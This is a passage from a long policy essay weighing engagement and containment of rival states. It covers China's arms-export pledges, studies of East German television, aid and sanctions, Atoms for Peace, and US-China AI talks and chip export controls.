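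The pledges worked much better against large, identifiable deals than against sales of parts and expertise. China also read its promises narrowly. It accepted the missile guidelines but not the annex listing the components they covered, so it could sell Iran guidance equipment while claiming to comply.

The 1997 pledge achieved the most. The uranium plant would have made the gas that centrifuges use, a step towards enrichment that Iran lacked. Iran later built such a plant itself, so American pressure delayed it by some years. The reactor agreement may not have been the main reward, however. Chinese officials told Gill and Medeiros that the country's nuclear industry could already buy from France, Russia and Canada, and that the leaders cancelled the projects mainly to improve relations with the United States. The bargain worked because China valued the wider relationship, which decades of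 less conditional engagement had built. China's restraint therefore depended on the relationship staying good, and in late 1997 a Chinese official implied that his government could resume the trade.

China accepted other restraints more because of its own interests or image. When American officials objected to its sales of newer anti-ship missiles to Iran, they pointed out that China increasingly needed oil from the Persian Gulf, where Iran could use the missiles. China promised in 1997 to stop the sales, and the CIA reported the next year that it apparently had. The nuclear test ban involved no bargain with Washington. By early 1996 China was the only country still testing. Its neighbours were protesting and Japan had suspended grant aid. China tested for the last time that July and signed the treaty in September, over the objections of its weapons scientists, but has never ratified it.

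China refused to accept limits on the size of its own arsenal. In the early 1980s it said it would consider joining arms talks once the superpowers had cut their arsenals by half. By 1988, as cuts of that size were becoming conceivable, it wanted "drastic" cuts. Frank Klotz, a nuclear official under President Obama, said China did not appear "the least bit interested" in formal talks on limiting its weapons, according to *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019). China gained some money and influence from exports to Iran, but it regarded its own arsenal as the guarantee of its sovereignty, and the United States never offered it anything of comparable value.

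Evan Medeiros, co-author of the earlier study, argued in *Reluctant Restraint* (2007) that American diplomacy played a "significant and enduring role" in changing Chinese policy, according to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of the book. The record since then supports a narrower claim. The Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026) reports that, according to US government sources, the Chinese state has ended its direct involvement in nuclear and missile transfers, but companies and individuals in China still supply Iran and North Korea. Defence Industry Europe's *CRS report warns Chinese entities continue to support Iran, North Korea* reports that in April 2026 the State Department described entities in China as Iran's primary source for a range of ballistic-missile equipment.

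It is hard to know how much of this trade Beijing permits. The head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency said in 2004 that firms sometimes acted without the government's knowledge, which implies that at other times it knew. Given its control over its citizens, Beijing could probably do more to stop repeat offenders if it wanted to.

### Did engagement fail?

Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, who had both worked on Asia policy under Obama, argued in *The China Reckoning* (2018) that trade and diplomacy had not opened China's politics or kept its economy opening. They also argued that American military power had not stopped Beijing from challenging the American-led order. They were therefore criticising the containment in American policy as much as the engagement, and they recommended humbler expectations of both. They went on to help run China policy for President Biden, and in 2021 Campbell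 declared the period of engagement over. In *The Fault Lines in China's Power* (2026), Ratner wanted more leverage. He complained that Beijing had spent years finding where it could put pressure on the United States, while the United States was not ready to exploit the anxieties of China's leaders.

Johnston replies that the critics are judging engagement by a promise its designers didn't make. Officials expected trade to make Chinese society more liberal, but they usually said the government would change only under further pressure, if at all. He argues that China had become more supportive of international arrangements in five of the six areas Clinton listed in 1997, with human rights the exception.

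Johnston is right that the officials hedged. But Clinton's "inevitable" and Zoellick's claim about closed politics are strong predictions, and politicians who sell a policy on a hope can't entirely disown that hope when the policy disappoints. Johnston also shows only that engagement was "associated with" better compliance, which may have had other causes. He credits China with keeping to the arms-control agreements it has joined, although it declined to join those that would have limited its arsenal. Melanie Sisson's conclusion, reported in Brookings' *Does the United States need a China rethink?*, seems fairer: China's compliance is better than Americans tend to say and worse than Beijing claims.

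John Mearsheimer's objection to engagement would hold even if Johnston were right. In *The Inevitable Rivalry* (2021), Mearsheimer argues that any state as large and rich as China would try to dominate its region, whether or not it was a democracy. He thinks the United States built up its own rival by helping China grow, and that this may have been the worst strategic blunder any country has made in recent history. He would have denied China normal tariff rates and advanced technology.

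His argument depends partly on how much the United States could have slowed China down. China's economy grew by roughly 8% to 9% a year in the two decades after 2001, and by most outside estimates its military budget stayed at around 2% of national income. If access to the American market added one percentage point to yearly growth, then without it the economy and the military budget would both have been about 17% smaller after 20 years, or about 43% smaller if it added three points. Nobody knows the true figure, and Europe and Japan might have bought much of what Americans did not. If it was one point, China without that access would still have become a formidable rival, with more reason to resent the United States.

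Mearsheimer's argument rests on structural realism, which explains states' behaviour by the distribution of power between them. This theory also doesn't settle whether to engage China, because *Twenty Years' Crisis* finds that American administrations defended economic engagement partly with structural realist arguments.

### Reformers and the party

Trade helped economic reformers for a time. Zhu Rongji, China's prime minister from 1998 to 2003, used the terms of WTO entry to push through changes he already wanted to make to state companies. China's largest tariff cuts also came after it joined. But the US Congress had made normal tariffs on Chinese goods permanent, which ended its yearly vote on them, and WTO membership could not easily be revoked. As with West Germany's recognition of East Germany, the largest reward came early and left less to bargain with. According to OECD figures that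 Johnston cites, China raised barriers in ten service sectors and lowered them in eight between 2014 and 2018, although most of the increases were small and the average level fell slightly.

Surveys suggest that contact also made some people more liberal. City-dwellers who travel abroad or work in joint ventures tend to be less nationalistic than other Chinese people. The difference could be a selection effect, since people who already like foreigners are more likely to seek work with them.

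The party responded to these changes by tightening control. According to the LSE USAPP blog's *Book Review* (2025), the political scientist David Shambaugh argues in *Breaking the Engagement* (2025) that China's leaders became more paranoid as the country opened up. East Germany's rulers had feared contact for the same reason, but China's had a growing economy, which paid for police and gave most people a reason to be patient. Shambaugh also criticises Americans for wanting to remake China, though The Cipher Brief notes that he holds Beijing primarily responsible for the breakdown. If he is right, engagement changed Chinese society as its supporters predicted, and that change helped provoke the repression.

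Trade may still have mattered less than party politics. Cato Unbound's *Perhaps No One Lost China* (2018) attributes the return to one-man rule partly to the perceived failures of collective leadership under Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, and to the scandal around Bo Xilai, an ambitious provincial boss. It notes that Li Keqiang might have been chosen as Hu's successor instead of Xi in 2007. Had he been, American policy would have been the same, but historians might now describe it as a qualified success.

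### China without engagement

Critics of engagement need to explain why a contained China would have been safer. Johnston describes a worse alternative, in which a poor, militarised and hostile China works harder to help North Korea and Iran get nuclear weapons. This is speculative, but the two decades before Nixon's visit give it some support. The United States refused to recognise Beijing and banned trade with it, while China fought its neighbours, armed revolutionaries in South-East Asia and built a nuclear bomb. The Communist Party survived this isolation and a famine that killed tens of millions of people, so it might well have survived another 30 years of containment.

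Mao's China was reckless partly because of Mao, so China might have behaved better under Deng even if it had remained contained. It would also have had a much weaker navy. Engagement may therefore have made war less likely in any given year but much more destructive if it came. The worked example at the start leaves out this possibility because it treats every disaster as equally bad.

The years since the United States turned towards containment in 2017 and 2018 are a partial test of what happens when engagement ends. China has not become less repressive, and in 2020 it imposed a harsh security law on Hong Kong. The Pentagon estimated that China had a nuclear arsenal in the low 200s of warheads in 2020, and *Pentagon Says Chinese Nuclear Arsenal Still Growing* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that the estimate had passed 600 by mid-2024. Engagement had helped pay for the industry that made the expansion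 possible, but China built most of those weapons after engagement had ended. Its leaders may have expanded the arsenal because they felt threatened, or because they could now afford to.

The turn has also made bargaining harder. American officials still invite China to cooperate where interests overlap, while denying it advanced chips and strengthening their forces nearby. Peter Harris, in 19FortyFive's *The Return of Congagement?*, asks why Beijing would see this as anything but a politer form of containment. China gave up its reactor deal with Iran because it wanted better relations with Washington and thought it could have them. If its leaders now expect American hostility whatever they do, they have much less reason to make a similar concession again.

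## Natural experiments and cross-country statistics

Because nobody can rerun China's last fifty years under a different American policy, researchers compare many people, districts or countries that received different amounts of contact, money or pressure. The main problem is again the selection effect, which also arises among individuals because they choose what to watch and whom to meet.

The usual remedy is to control for known differences, such as income or distance, by comparing cases that are alike in those respects. This doesn't remove the effect of differences that nobody measured. A natural experiment gives stronger evidence because an accident, such as a range of hills or a rota in Brussels, determines who gets more of the treatment. But useful accidents are rare, and studies based on them tend to answer a narrower question than the one policymakers are asking.

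### West German television

West German television reached most East German homes, in the viewers' own language. The political scientist Holger Kern doubts both parts of the common account of its role. The first part is that it undermined the regime by showing a richer and freer country every evening. The second, which The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011) quotes him summarising, is that West German channels spread news of the 1989 protests while East German channels ignored or denounced them.

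In *Opium for the Masses*, Kern and Hainmueller (2009) tested the claim about attitudes. Hills and distance kept the West German television signal from reaching most of the Dresden district. An East German research institute surveyed 3,564 people in Dresden and seven other districts between November 1988 and February 1989, and researchers gained access to the classified results after reunification. In Dresden, 64% of respondents never watched West German television, compared with 2% in the other districts.

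When Kern and Hainmueller compared viewers with non-viewers, they found almost no difference in support for the regime. But people who disliked the regime may have been more likely to watch. Kern and Hainmueller therefore used respondents' district as an instrument, meaning something that changes people's exposure and affects their opinions in no other way. About 98% of respondents outside Dresden watched at least occasionally, against 32% in Dresden, a gap of 66 percentage points. For example, if support were 0.14 points higher outside Dresden and television were the only cause, the effect on those who watched because of where they lived would be 0.14 divided by 0.66, or about 0.21 points.

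Television raised support for the regime by an estimated 0.19 to 0.26 points on a scale from 1 to 4. People who could watch it felt more attached to East Germany and more convinced of Marxism-Leninism. They were also more satisfied with their leisure, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, which suggests that they watched mainly for entertainment and found life under the regime easier to bear.

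Other evidence supports the same conclusion. In 1988 Dresden residents filed 16.4 new applications to emigrate per thousand people, against an average of about 7.5 across the eight districts. Within the Dresden district, counties with no reception had more than twice the application rate of counties with at least some. When the town of Weissenberg illegally installed a satellite dish, local officials reported that residents had become more content and had withdrawn all their applications to leave. The officials were pleading to keep the dish, so they had a reason to exaggerate.

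Some of the gap between Dresden and the rest of the country may reflect anger in Dresden rather than contentment elsewhere. People may resent lacking something that others enjoy, and Dresden residents complained to the authorities about the poor reception. If so, the regime would have lost less by blocking the signal for everyone than the estimate implies. East Berlin also had an above-average emigration rate despite good reception, and the survey covered mostly teenagers and young adults. Kern and Hainmueller did find similar effects in a 1984 survey and in Greifswald, a northern town that also lacked reception, so the results are less likely to be peculiar to Dresden.

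Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern (2015) tested the claim about protest in *A spatial analysis of the impact of West German television* by comparing counties with and without reception. They used records of 2,734 protest events between September 1989 and March 1990, many of them from police and secret police files. According to their summary in Good Authority, *How did West German TV affect East German protests?* (2015), counties without reception were no more likely to see protests than counties with it, after controlling for more than 20 social and economic differences. This counts against the common account, which predicts fewer protests where people could not see the news.

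However, comparing counties cannot rule out an effect on the whole country. Someone in Leipzig could see a demonstration on television and telephone a cousin in Dresden, who might then join one. Crabtree and colleagues allowed for protest spreading between neighbouring counties, but television news that spread quickly by word of mouth could have encouraged protest everywhere without producing a measurable difference between counties. The two studies are therefore better evidence that television did not make its own viewers more likely to protest than that it played no part in the 1989 protests.

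### Visitors from the West

In *Mass Media and the Diffusion of Collective Action in Authoritarian Regimes*, Crabtree, Kern and Pfaff examined the East German uprising of 1953, which observers on both sides blamed on an American-run radio station in Berlin. They found no evidence that the broadcasts spread the revolt and concluded that social ties probably did.

Stegmann (2018), in *The Effects of Across-Regime Interpersonal Contact on the Support for Authoritarian Regimes*, offers a more direct test. In 1972 East Germany agreed to make it easier for West Germans to visit family and friends, and it simplified the procedure further for districts near the border. Stegmann used regression discontinuity to compare districts just inside this zone with districts just outside it, which should be much alike except for the visiting rules. The two groups had similar communist vote shares in 1946 and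 similar levels of protest in 1953, and all the districts could receive West German television.

Districts inside the zone received 13.5% more Western visitors and had 25% more days of protest in 1989. In the free election of March 1990, the communists' successor party did 9.6% worse there. If the 9.6% is a proportion of the party's vote, the loss was about 1.6 percentage points, since the party won 16.4% nationally. People in these districts also placed less value on dutifulness and performance at work, the virtues the regime had promoted.

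The protest effect is surprisingly large for such a small difference in visits. Seventeen years of extra visits may have added up, or the simpler rules may have brought different visitors, who stayed longer or talked more freely. The districts may also have differed in some way Stegmann didn't measure. He checked whether chance could explain the results by repeating the analysis with 500 imaginary zones, and rarely found effects like the real ones.

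Together, the German studies suggest that the kind of contact matters. Television offered escape, whereas visiting relatives could answer questions about life in the West, such as what a flat cost. This supports the defenders of Ostpolitik, because West Germany had to negotiate for visits, while television crossed the border without an agreement. But the regime collapsed in every district at once, so none of these comparisons can show whether contact made it collapse sooner. Stegmann measured protest and voting only after the regime had begun to lose control. The visits may have made people more willing to protest once it seemed safe, without making it seem safe any sooner.

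### Aid and human rights

Researchers have disagreed for decades about the effects of aid, which reaches a government more directly than television does. AidData's *Perceptions matter* describes a well-known study by the World Bank economist Stephen Knack, who found no evidence that countries receiving more aid between the 1970s and 2000 became more democratic. But donors may send aid to countries in trouble, which would hide a benefit, or reward countries already improving, which would exaggerate one.

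Carnegie and Marinov (2017), in *Foreign aid, human rights and democracy promotion*, studied changes in aid that seem to have little to do with the recipient's conduct. The presidency of the Council of the European Union rotates among member governments every six months. The country that holds it in the second half of the year, when the Council settles the budget, has some influence over who receives aid. They found that former colonies received considerably more aid when their old ruler held the presidency in those months, and that human rights and democracy then improved.

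In a preliminary draft, *Strategy and Volatility in Foreign Aid Allocation*, Iannantuoni (2021) repeated the analysis with the same data for 1986 to 2005. She found that a former colony's aid rose by about 16% after its old ruler's turn in the presidency. An increase of that size raised the country's score for civil and political freedoms by roughly 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 14. Countries whose old rulers held the presidency in the first half of the year, too early to shape the budget, received no extra aid, as the theory predicts.

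She also tried a second instrument (the share of the presidency holder's own aid that went to each country) and a newer human rights measure that accounts for monitors becoming stricter over time. The table shows the effect of doubling EU aid, calculated from her estimates without additional controls.

| Outcome | Former-colony instrument | Donor's own aid as instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Civil and political freedoms (0 to 14) | +1.4 | +0.7 |
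| Democracy (−10 to +10) | +1.6 | +0.1 |
| Newer human rights measure | +0.06 | −0.06 |

Only the results in the first row are statistically significant. The former-colony instrument also has a weakness, because the average gain in aid may come from a minority of recipients, and nobody knows exactly which ones. When Iannantuoni compared countries within single years, only France's former colonies received significantly more aid under their old ruler's presidency, and after two of Britain's three presidencies its former colonies received less than other countries. Across all years, 49 of the 109 former colonies tended to receive less aid after their old ruler's presidency.

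The improvement was also short-lived, according to Carnegie and Marinov. Devpolicy's *Aid, democracy and rights* (2013), which discusses an earlier version of their paper, reports that the improvement faded as the extra aid tapered off, more slowly for democracy than for human rights. Carnegie and Marinov think the aid worked because it came with conditions. A government that releases prisoners to keep a grant has less reason to leave them free once the grant ends. This fits what we would expect from conditional engagement, with behaviour improving for as long as the payments continue but little sign that the recipient has changed its aims.

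Ahmed (2016) used a similar method on American aid and reached the opposite conclusion. The amount the United States gives varies with how divided the House of Representatives is, which recipients do not control. Across 150 countries between 1972 and 2008, Ahmed found that American aid harmed political rights and increased repression, apparently because governments that relied on it had less need to tax their citizens and so less need to answer to them. However, the level of division in the House in a given year is the same for every recipient, so anything else that varied with American politics could distort the result.

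Both studies could be right, since they concern different donors and different sums. If the European money came with conditions and much of the American money bought bases or votes at the United Nations, European aid could have improved rights while American aid damaged them. Neither study assigned conditions at random, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

### Money, visits and time in office

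Some critics say that engagement helps a rival government stay in power. Ahmed tested that claim in an earlier article, *The Perils of Unearned Foreign Income* (2012), which covered governments in 97 countries from 1975 to 2004. He found that aid and remittances (money that workers abroad send home) made governments in more autocratic countries less likely to lose power. Remittances go to families, but they let a government spend less on welfare and more on its supporters.

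A government that looks secure may attract more aid, so Ahmed also used the oil price as an instrument. When oil is expensive, Gulf states give more aid to poor Muslim countries that produce no oil, and migrant workers in the Gulf send more money home. The results were similar. But expensive oil also affects poor countries in other ways, such as by raising their fuel bills, and a grant from a Gulf monarchy probably carries different conditions from an arms-control deal with Washington.

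These results bear on the trade-off between yearly risk and lifetime described at the beginning. A regime with a constant yearly chance *h* of falling lasts 1/*h* years on average, so a 10% chance means an average of 10 years. Benefits that cut the chance to 8% would extend this to 12.5 years. If they also halved the yearly risk of a disaster, the cumulative risk would still fall. Engagement would have to cut the chance of collapse to about 5% to cancel out the gain. So even if aid does lengthen a government's life, that doesn't show that engagement was a mistake.

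Access to credit may help leaders in the same way aid does. *Sovereign Credit and the Fate of Leaders* (DiGiuseppe and Shea, 2015) links leaders' time in office to the terms on which their governments can borrow. Reverse causation is an especially strong explanation here, because lenders charge more when they expect a government to fall. West Germany's guarantee of loans to East Germany is unusual in that politicians, rather than bankers, decided to continue the credit.

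Malis and Smith (2021), in *State Visits and Leader Survival*, argue that when an American president spends scarce time on a foreign leader, that leader's opponents at home infer that he has powerful support and are less inclined to move against him. They find that leaders who receive such attention are less likely to lose office. But presidents presumably also prefer to spend time on leaders they expect to stay in office, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a visit from what the president already knew. The theory depends on this selection, because opponents would learn little from a visit if presidents chose whom to visit carelessly. Still, if the argument is even partly right, recognition is a larger concession than its low financial cost suggests.

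The engager may also get little in return. Sullivan, Tessman and Li (2011), in *US Military Aid and Recipient State Cooperation*, found that countries receiving more American military aid between 1990 and 2004 generally cooperated less with the United States afterwards. Countries that cooperated were then likely to have their aid reduced. Washington may have given the most aid to difficult partners it needed, in which case the aid did not cause the difficulty. Either way, a government watching this pattern would learn that being troublesome brought more aid than being helpful, which is the moral hazard in Bapat's model of military aid.

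### Do trading states fight less?

John Oneal and Bruce Russett produced the best-known statistics in favour of engagement through trade. For each pair of states in each year, they measured the trade between the two relative to the size of each economy. They used the figure for the less dependent state, reasoning that it has less to lose and is freer to start a fight. In *Triangulating Peace* (2001), which covers about a century up to 1992, they controlled for distance, alliances, relative power and democracy, and estimated that a pair with dependence one standard deviation above average had a roughly 43% lower yearly risk of a military dispute.

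But war and the fear of war also reduce trade. Merchants avoid a country that may soon be an enemy, and governments block trade with it. So two states may trade heavily because they already expect peace. Keshk, Pollins and Reuveny (2004), in *Trade Still Follows the Flag*, estimated both effects at once, with one equation for how conflict affects trade and another for how trade affects conflict. They found that conflict reduced trade, while the apparent effect of trade on conflict disappeared.

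Oneal and Russett answered with Håvard Hegre in *Trade Does Promote Peace* (2010). They argued that the equation for conflict did not properly control for distance and the size of the two states. Neighbours trade a lot, and they also fight a lot because they have borders to quarrel over and armies that can reach each other. Unless the model accounts for this, trade will seem to accompany war. After controlling for distance and size, they found that trade again reduced conflict. Keshk and his co-authors disputed the correction, and specialists still disagree about the modelling choices on which the result depends.

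The evidence that hostility reduces trade is stronger than the evidence that trade reduces hostility. A government that trades peacefully with a rival therefore shouldn't assume that the trade is preventing conflict.

The effect may also depend on whom the rival trades with. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, examined conflicts from 1950 to 2000 and found that trade between two countries made war between them less likely, but that openness to trade with the rest of the world made it more likely. A country with many other trading partners loses less when it fights one of them. Bringing a rival into the world economy therefore gives each new partner some leverage over it but weakens the leverage of its existing partners. By helping China into the World Trade Organization, for example, the United States also helped it find alternatives to American buyers. As in the other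 studies, countries didn't choose their trading partners at random, which weakens the finding, and most of the wars involved neighbours rather than distant great powers.

### How often sanctions work

Economic sanctions, the alternative to engagement, succeeded in 40 of the 115 cases since 1914 (about 35%) covered in the 1990 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, the standard history by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the target did what the sanctioning government wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They counted a case as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more.

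Robert Pape re-examined those 40 cases in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) and accepted only five.

| Pape's verdict on the 40 successes | Cases |
|---|---|
| Military force, used or threatened, settled the matter | 18 |
| The target never made the concession | 8 |
| A trade dispute rather than a political one | 6 |
| Impossible to determine | 3 |
| Success for sanctions | 5 |

Pape counted sanctions as successful in about 4% of the 115 cases. Much of the difference between his count and that of Hufbauer and his co-authors comes from how they define success. Hufbauer's team credited sanctions that contributed to a result alongside other pressure, while Pape asked whether sanctions could replace force. Pape's test is too strict for judging a mixed policy of containment, because governments rarely have to choose just one instrument, but it is a fair test of the claim that sanctions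 offer a peaceful alternative to war.

The Global Sanctions Data Base offers a much larger sample. Its first version, which Felbermayr and colleagues published in 2020, lists 729 sanctions between 1950 and 2016, and later releases contain more than 1,300. In the first version, the success rate rose until the mid-1990s and then fell. The compilers rely largely on official statements and press reports to decide whether a sanction met its aims, and a government that imposed sanctions has a reason to say they worked. Governments have also increasingly used sanctions to promote democracy and human rights, goals that threaten a dictator's hold on power and give him a strong reason to resist. The falling rate may reflect more ambitious demands as much as weaker sanctions.

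None of these figures shows that engagement would have worked better with the same targets, because a government that tries persuasion before sanctions will sanction mainly the regimes it couldn't persuade.

### Atoms for Peace

The hardest cases for engagement are those in which the benefits offered could help a rival become more dangerous. The largest example is civilian nuclear technology, which the United States began to share in the 1950s. On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers contribute uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity. He hoped the contributions would also reduce the stock available for bombs. The Soviet Union and Britain had already tested their own bombs, so secrecy was failing, and American officials wanted to lead the spread of the technology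 rather than leave that to Moscow.

Congress changed the law in 1954 to allow nuclear exports, and the International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957. Both superpowers went on building bombs, and the agency never became the bank of nuclear material that Eisenhower had described. Instead, governments mostly made deals directly with each other. The United States supplied research reactors and fuel to dozens of countries, including Iran, trained foreign scientists and published much of what it knew about separating plutonium. Recipients promised to use the help peacefully and, increasingly, to admit inspectors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made this a general bargain, giving states that renounced nuclear weapons a right to peaceful nuclear technology.

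India showed the danger in May 1974, when it tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on stricter rules.

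In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) asked whether India was typical. He collected more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000 and compared countries that had received such help with those that had not, controlling for wealth, threats from rivals and other likely motives for wanting a bomb. Countries with more agreements were more likely to start weapons programmes and to acquire weapons, especially if they also faced military threats. Fuhrmann argues that civilian help trains scientists and builds facilities, which makes a bomb cheaper and more feasible for a later leader who feels threatened.

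The main objection is that a government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to ask for a civilian reactor first. The ambition would then have led to the agreement, not the other way round. Controlling for military threats removes part of this problem, but nobody can measure a secret intention. Weapons programmes are also rare, so a few countries can change the result.

Other studies narrow the finding. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, studied sensitive help, such as plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium, and found that states receiving it were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to pursue or acquire weapons. He accepts that such programmes increase a country's technical ability, but argues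 that they also make a secret weapons effort easier to detect and make sanctions more damaging, because the country's power stations depend on foreign suppliers.

Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied help from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose projects include cancer treatment and pest control as well as work on nuclear fuel. They found that countries receiving help related to the fuel cycle were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. As with Fuhrmann's agreements, the causation may run the other way, since a government planning a bomb would ask for fuel projects rather than pest control. Either way, a request for fuel-cycle help gives an exporter reason for caution.

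The size of the risk depends heavily on how likely a country was to start a weapons programme without help. Suppose a typical country has a 0.2% chance of starting one each year, and civilian help doubles that to 0.4%. Over 50 years, the chance would rise from about 10% to about 18%. Most recipients would still not start a programme, but among 50 such countries the help would lead to about four extra programmes. An exporter would have to weigh those against the inspections that the same agreements made possible.

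### Why the threat may work better than the sanction

Several countries gave up nuclear ambitions under American pressure, but they rarely appear in lists of successful sanctions. Miller (2014) explains why in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*. In 1976 and 1977 Congress passed laws to cut off aid to countries that traded in equipment for enriching uranium or separating plutonium without accepting strict safeguards. From then on, a government that depended on the United States could expect to lose aid, and perhaps protection, if it started a bomb programme. Most governments that cared about this didn't start one. Those that went ahead, such as North Korea, had little American trade or aid to lose, so sanctions on them achieved little.

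An invented example shows how much this can distort the record. Suppose 20 governments are tempted to build a bomb, and 15 of them depend on American trade and protection. A credible threat of sanctions deters 12 of those 15. The other three go ahead, as do the five that don't depend on America, and sanctions stop one of these eight. A researcher who counted only imposed sanctions would report a success rate of 12.5%, although threats and sanctions together had prevented or ended 13 of the 20 programmes.

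Miller tested the argument on countries around the world between 1950 and 2000. As it predicts, states that depended on the United States became less likely to pursue nuclear weapons after the late 1970s. Other changes at about the same time, including the spread of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and stricter export rules after India's nuclear test, would not obviously have affected these states more than others. Miller also cites South Korea and Taiwan, which both relied on American protection and abandoned nuclear weapons work after Washington threatened to withdraw its support.

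South Korea and Taiwan were allies, so their experience may not apply to rivals. The threat worked because decades of trade, aid and military protection had given both governments much to lose. A government that refuses all dealings with a rival has no such benefits to withdraw. Sanctions may therefore deter best when engagement has come first, provided that the rival believes the benefits will stop if it takes the prohibited step and continue if it does not.

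## AI between governments: chip sales, export controls and the US-China dialogue

The United States is talking to China about the dangers of AI while trying to keep it from getting the chips that the most capable AI systems need. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of advanced American computing power abroad. Three days later President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China" but insisted on a "favorable balance of power" in the region (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026).

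### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They held no second round before President Biden left office. But when Biden and Xi met in Lima that November, they agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting.

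Under Trump, the two countries returned to AI during trade consultations in September 2026, just before Xi visited Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). During the visit, both governments announced that the leaders had agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House said that a regular dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to China's account, Xi said that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). Trump was less keen on sharing, and told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

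Bessent gave the dialogue more practical aims on 10 November. He expected the two governments to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

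### Two accounts of Shenzhen

The American account of the Shenzhen agreement comes mainly from a television interview. Bessent said on 20 November that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also said in the interview that no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved. This second limit is much looser, because a commander could order an attack and leave the choice of targets to software. The difference matters to both armed forces, and the Pentagon announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command, as Frudd (2026) notes in *Bessent*.

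China's account is broader and vaguer, covering every use of AI but setting no rule for armed forces. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

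The agreement is therefore a weak signal of intentions, since a government planning to ignore it could have made the same promise. The Lima statement covered fewer decisions, but both governments put their names to it. A spoken understanding may still be useful if it leads the two governments to define which decisions a human must make. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

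The ordinary military talks have made more progress. Officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. But The Korea Times reports that a memorandum on preventing accidents was moving slowly because American officials disagreed about it.

### Chip controls and reversals

The Biden administration began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China in October 2022. The table shows the main decisions since then.

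| Date | American decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Requires licences to sell China the most capable AI chips and the tools to make them |
| October 2023 | Tightens the technical limits after Nvidia designs chips that just meet them |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the new limits |
| July–August 2025 | Lets H20 sales resume in return for 15% of the revenue |
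| September 2025 | Extends controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, then suspends this within weeks |
| December 2025 | Announces that it will allow sales of the much stronger H200 in return for 25% |
| November 2026 | Requires licences for chips going to foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies |

The first rule limited how fast chips could exchange data, so Nvidia sold China a version of its best chip with slower links. The 2023 rule replaced that limit with one on performance density and extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to catch indirect shipments, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

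The Trump administration's reversals had little to do with how China behaved on AI. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that selling the H20 chip was part of a deal over Chinese magnets, and that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". The government also took a share of the revenue. Under conditional engagement, it would have exchanged the chips, a dangerous benefit, for something like safety testing or limits on military use rather than for money and minerals.

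China showed in 2025 that it could withdraw benefits too. On 29 September the United States extended its restrictions to any company at least half owned by a blacklisted one, which could affect tens of thousands of firms (Liu 2025, *Beijing’s anger at ‘extremely malicious’ US move to ramp up pressure*). China responded with sweeping controls on rare earths, which American industry needs, and a month later the two governments suspended their new restrictions for a year, according to a Greek version of a Financial Times analysis (Euro2day, *FT*). Each country had the kind of leverage over the other that Hirschman described.

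### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can rent time on one in another country. In January 2025 the analyst Dylan Patel said on a panel published as ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services. He also said Malaysia had built about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese companies. Meta had roughly that much capacity worldwide at the start of 2024.

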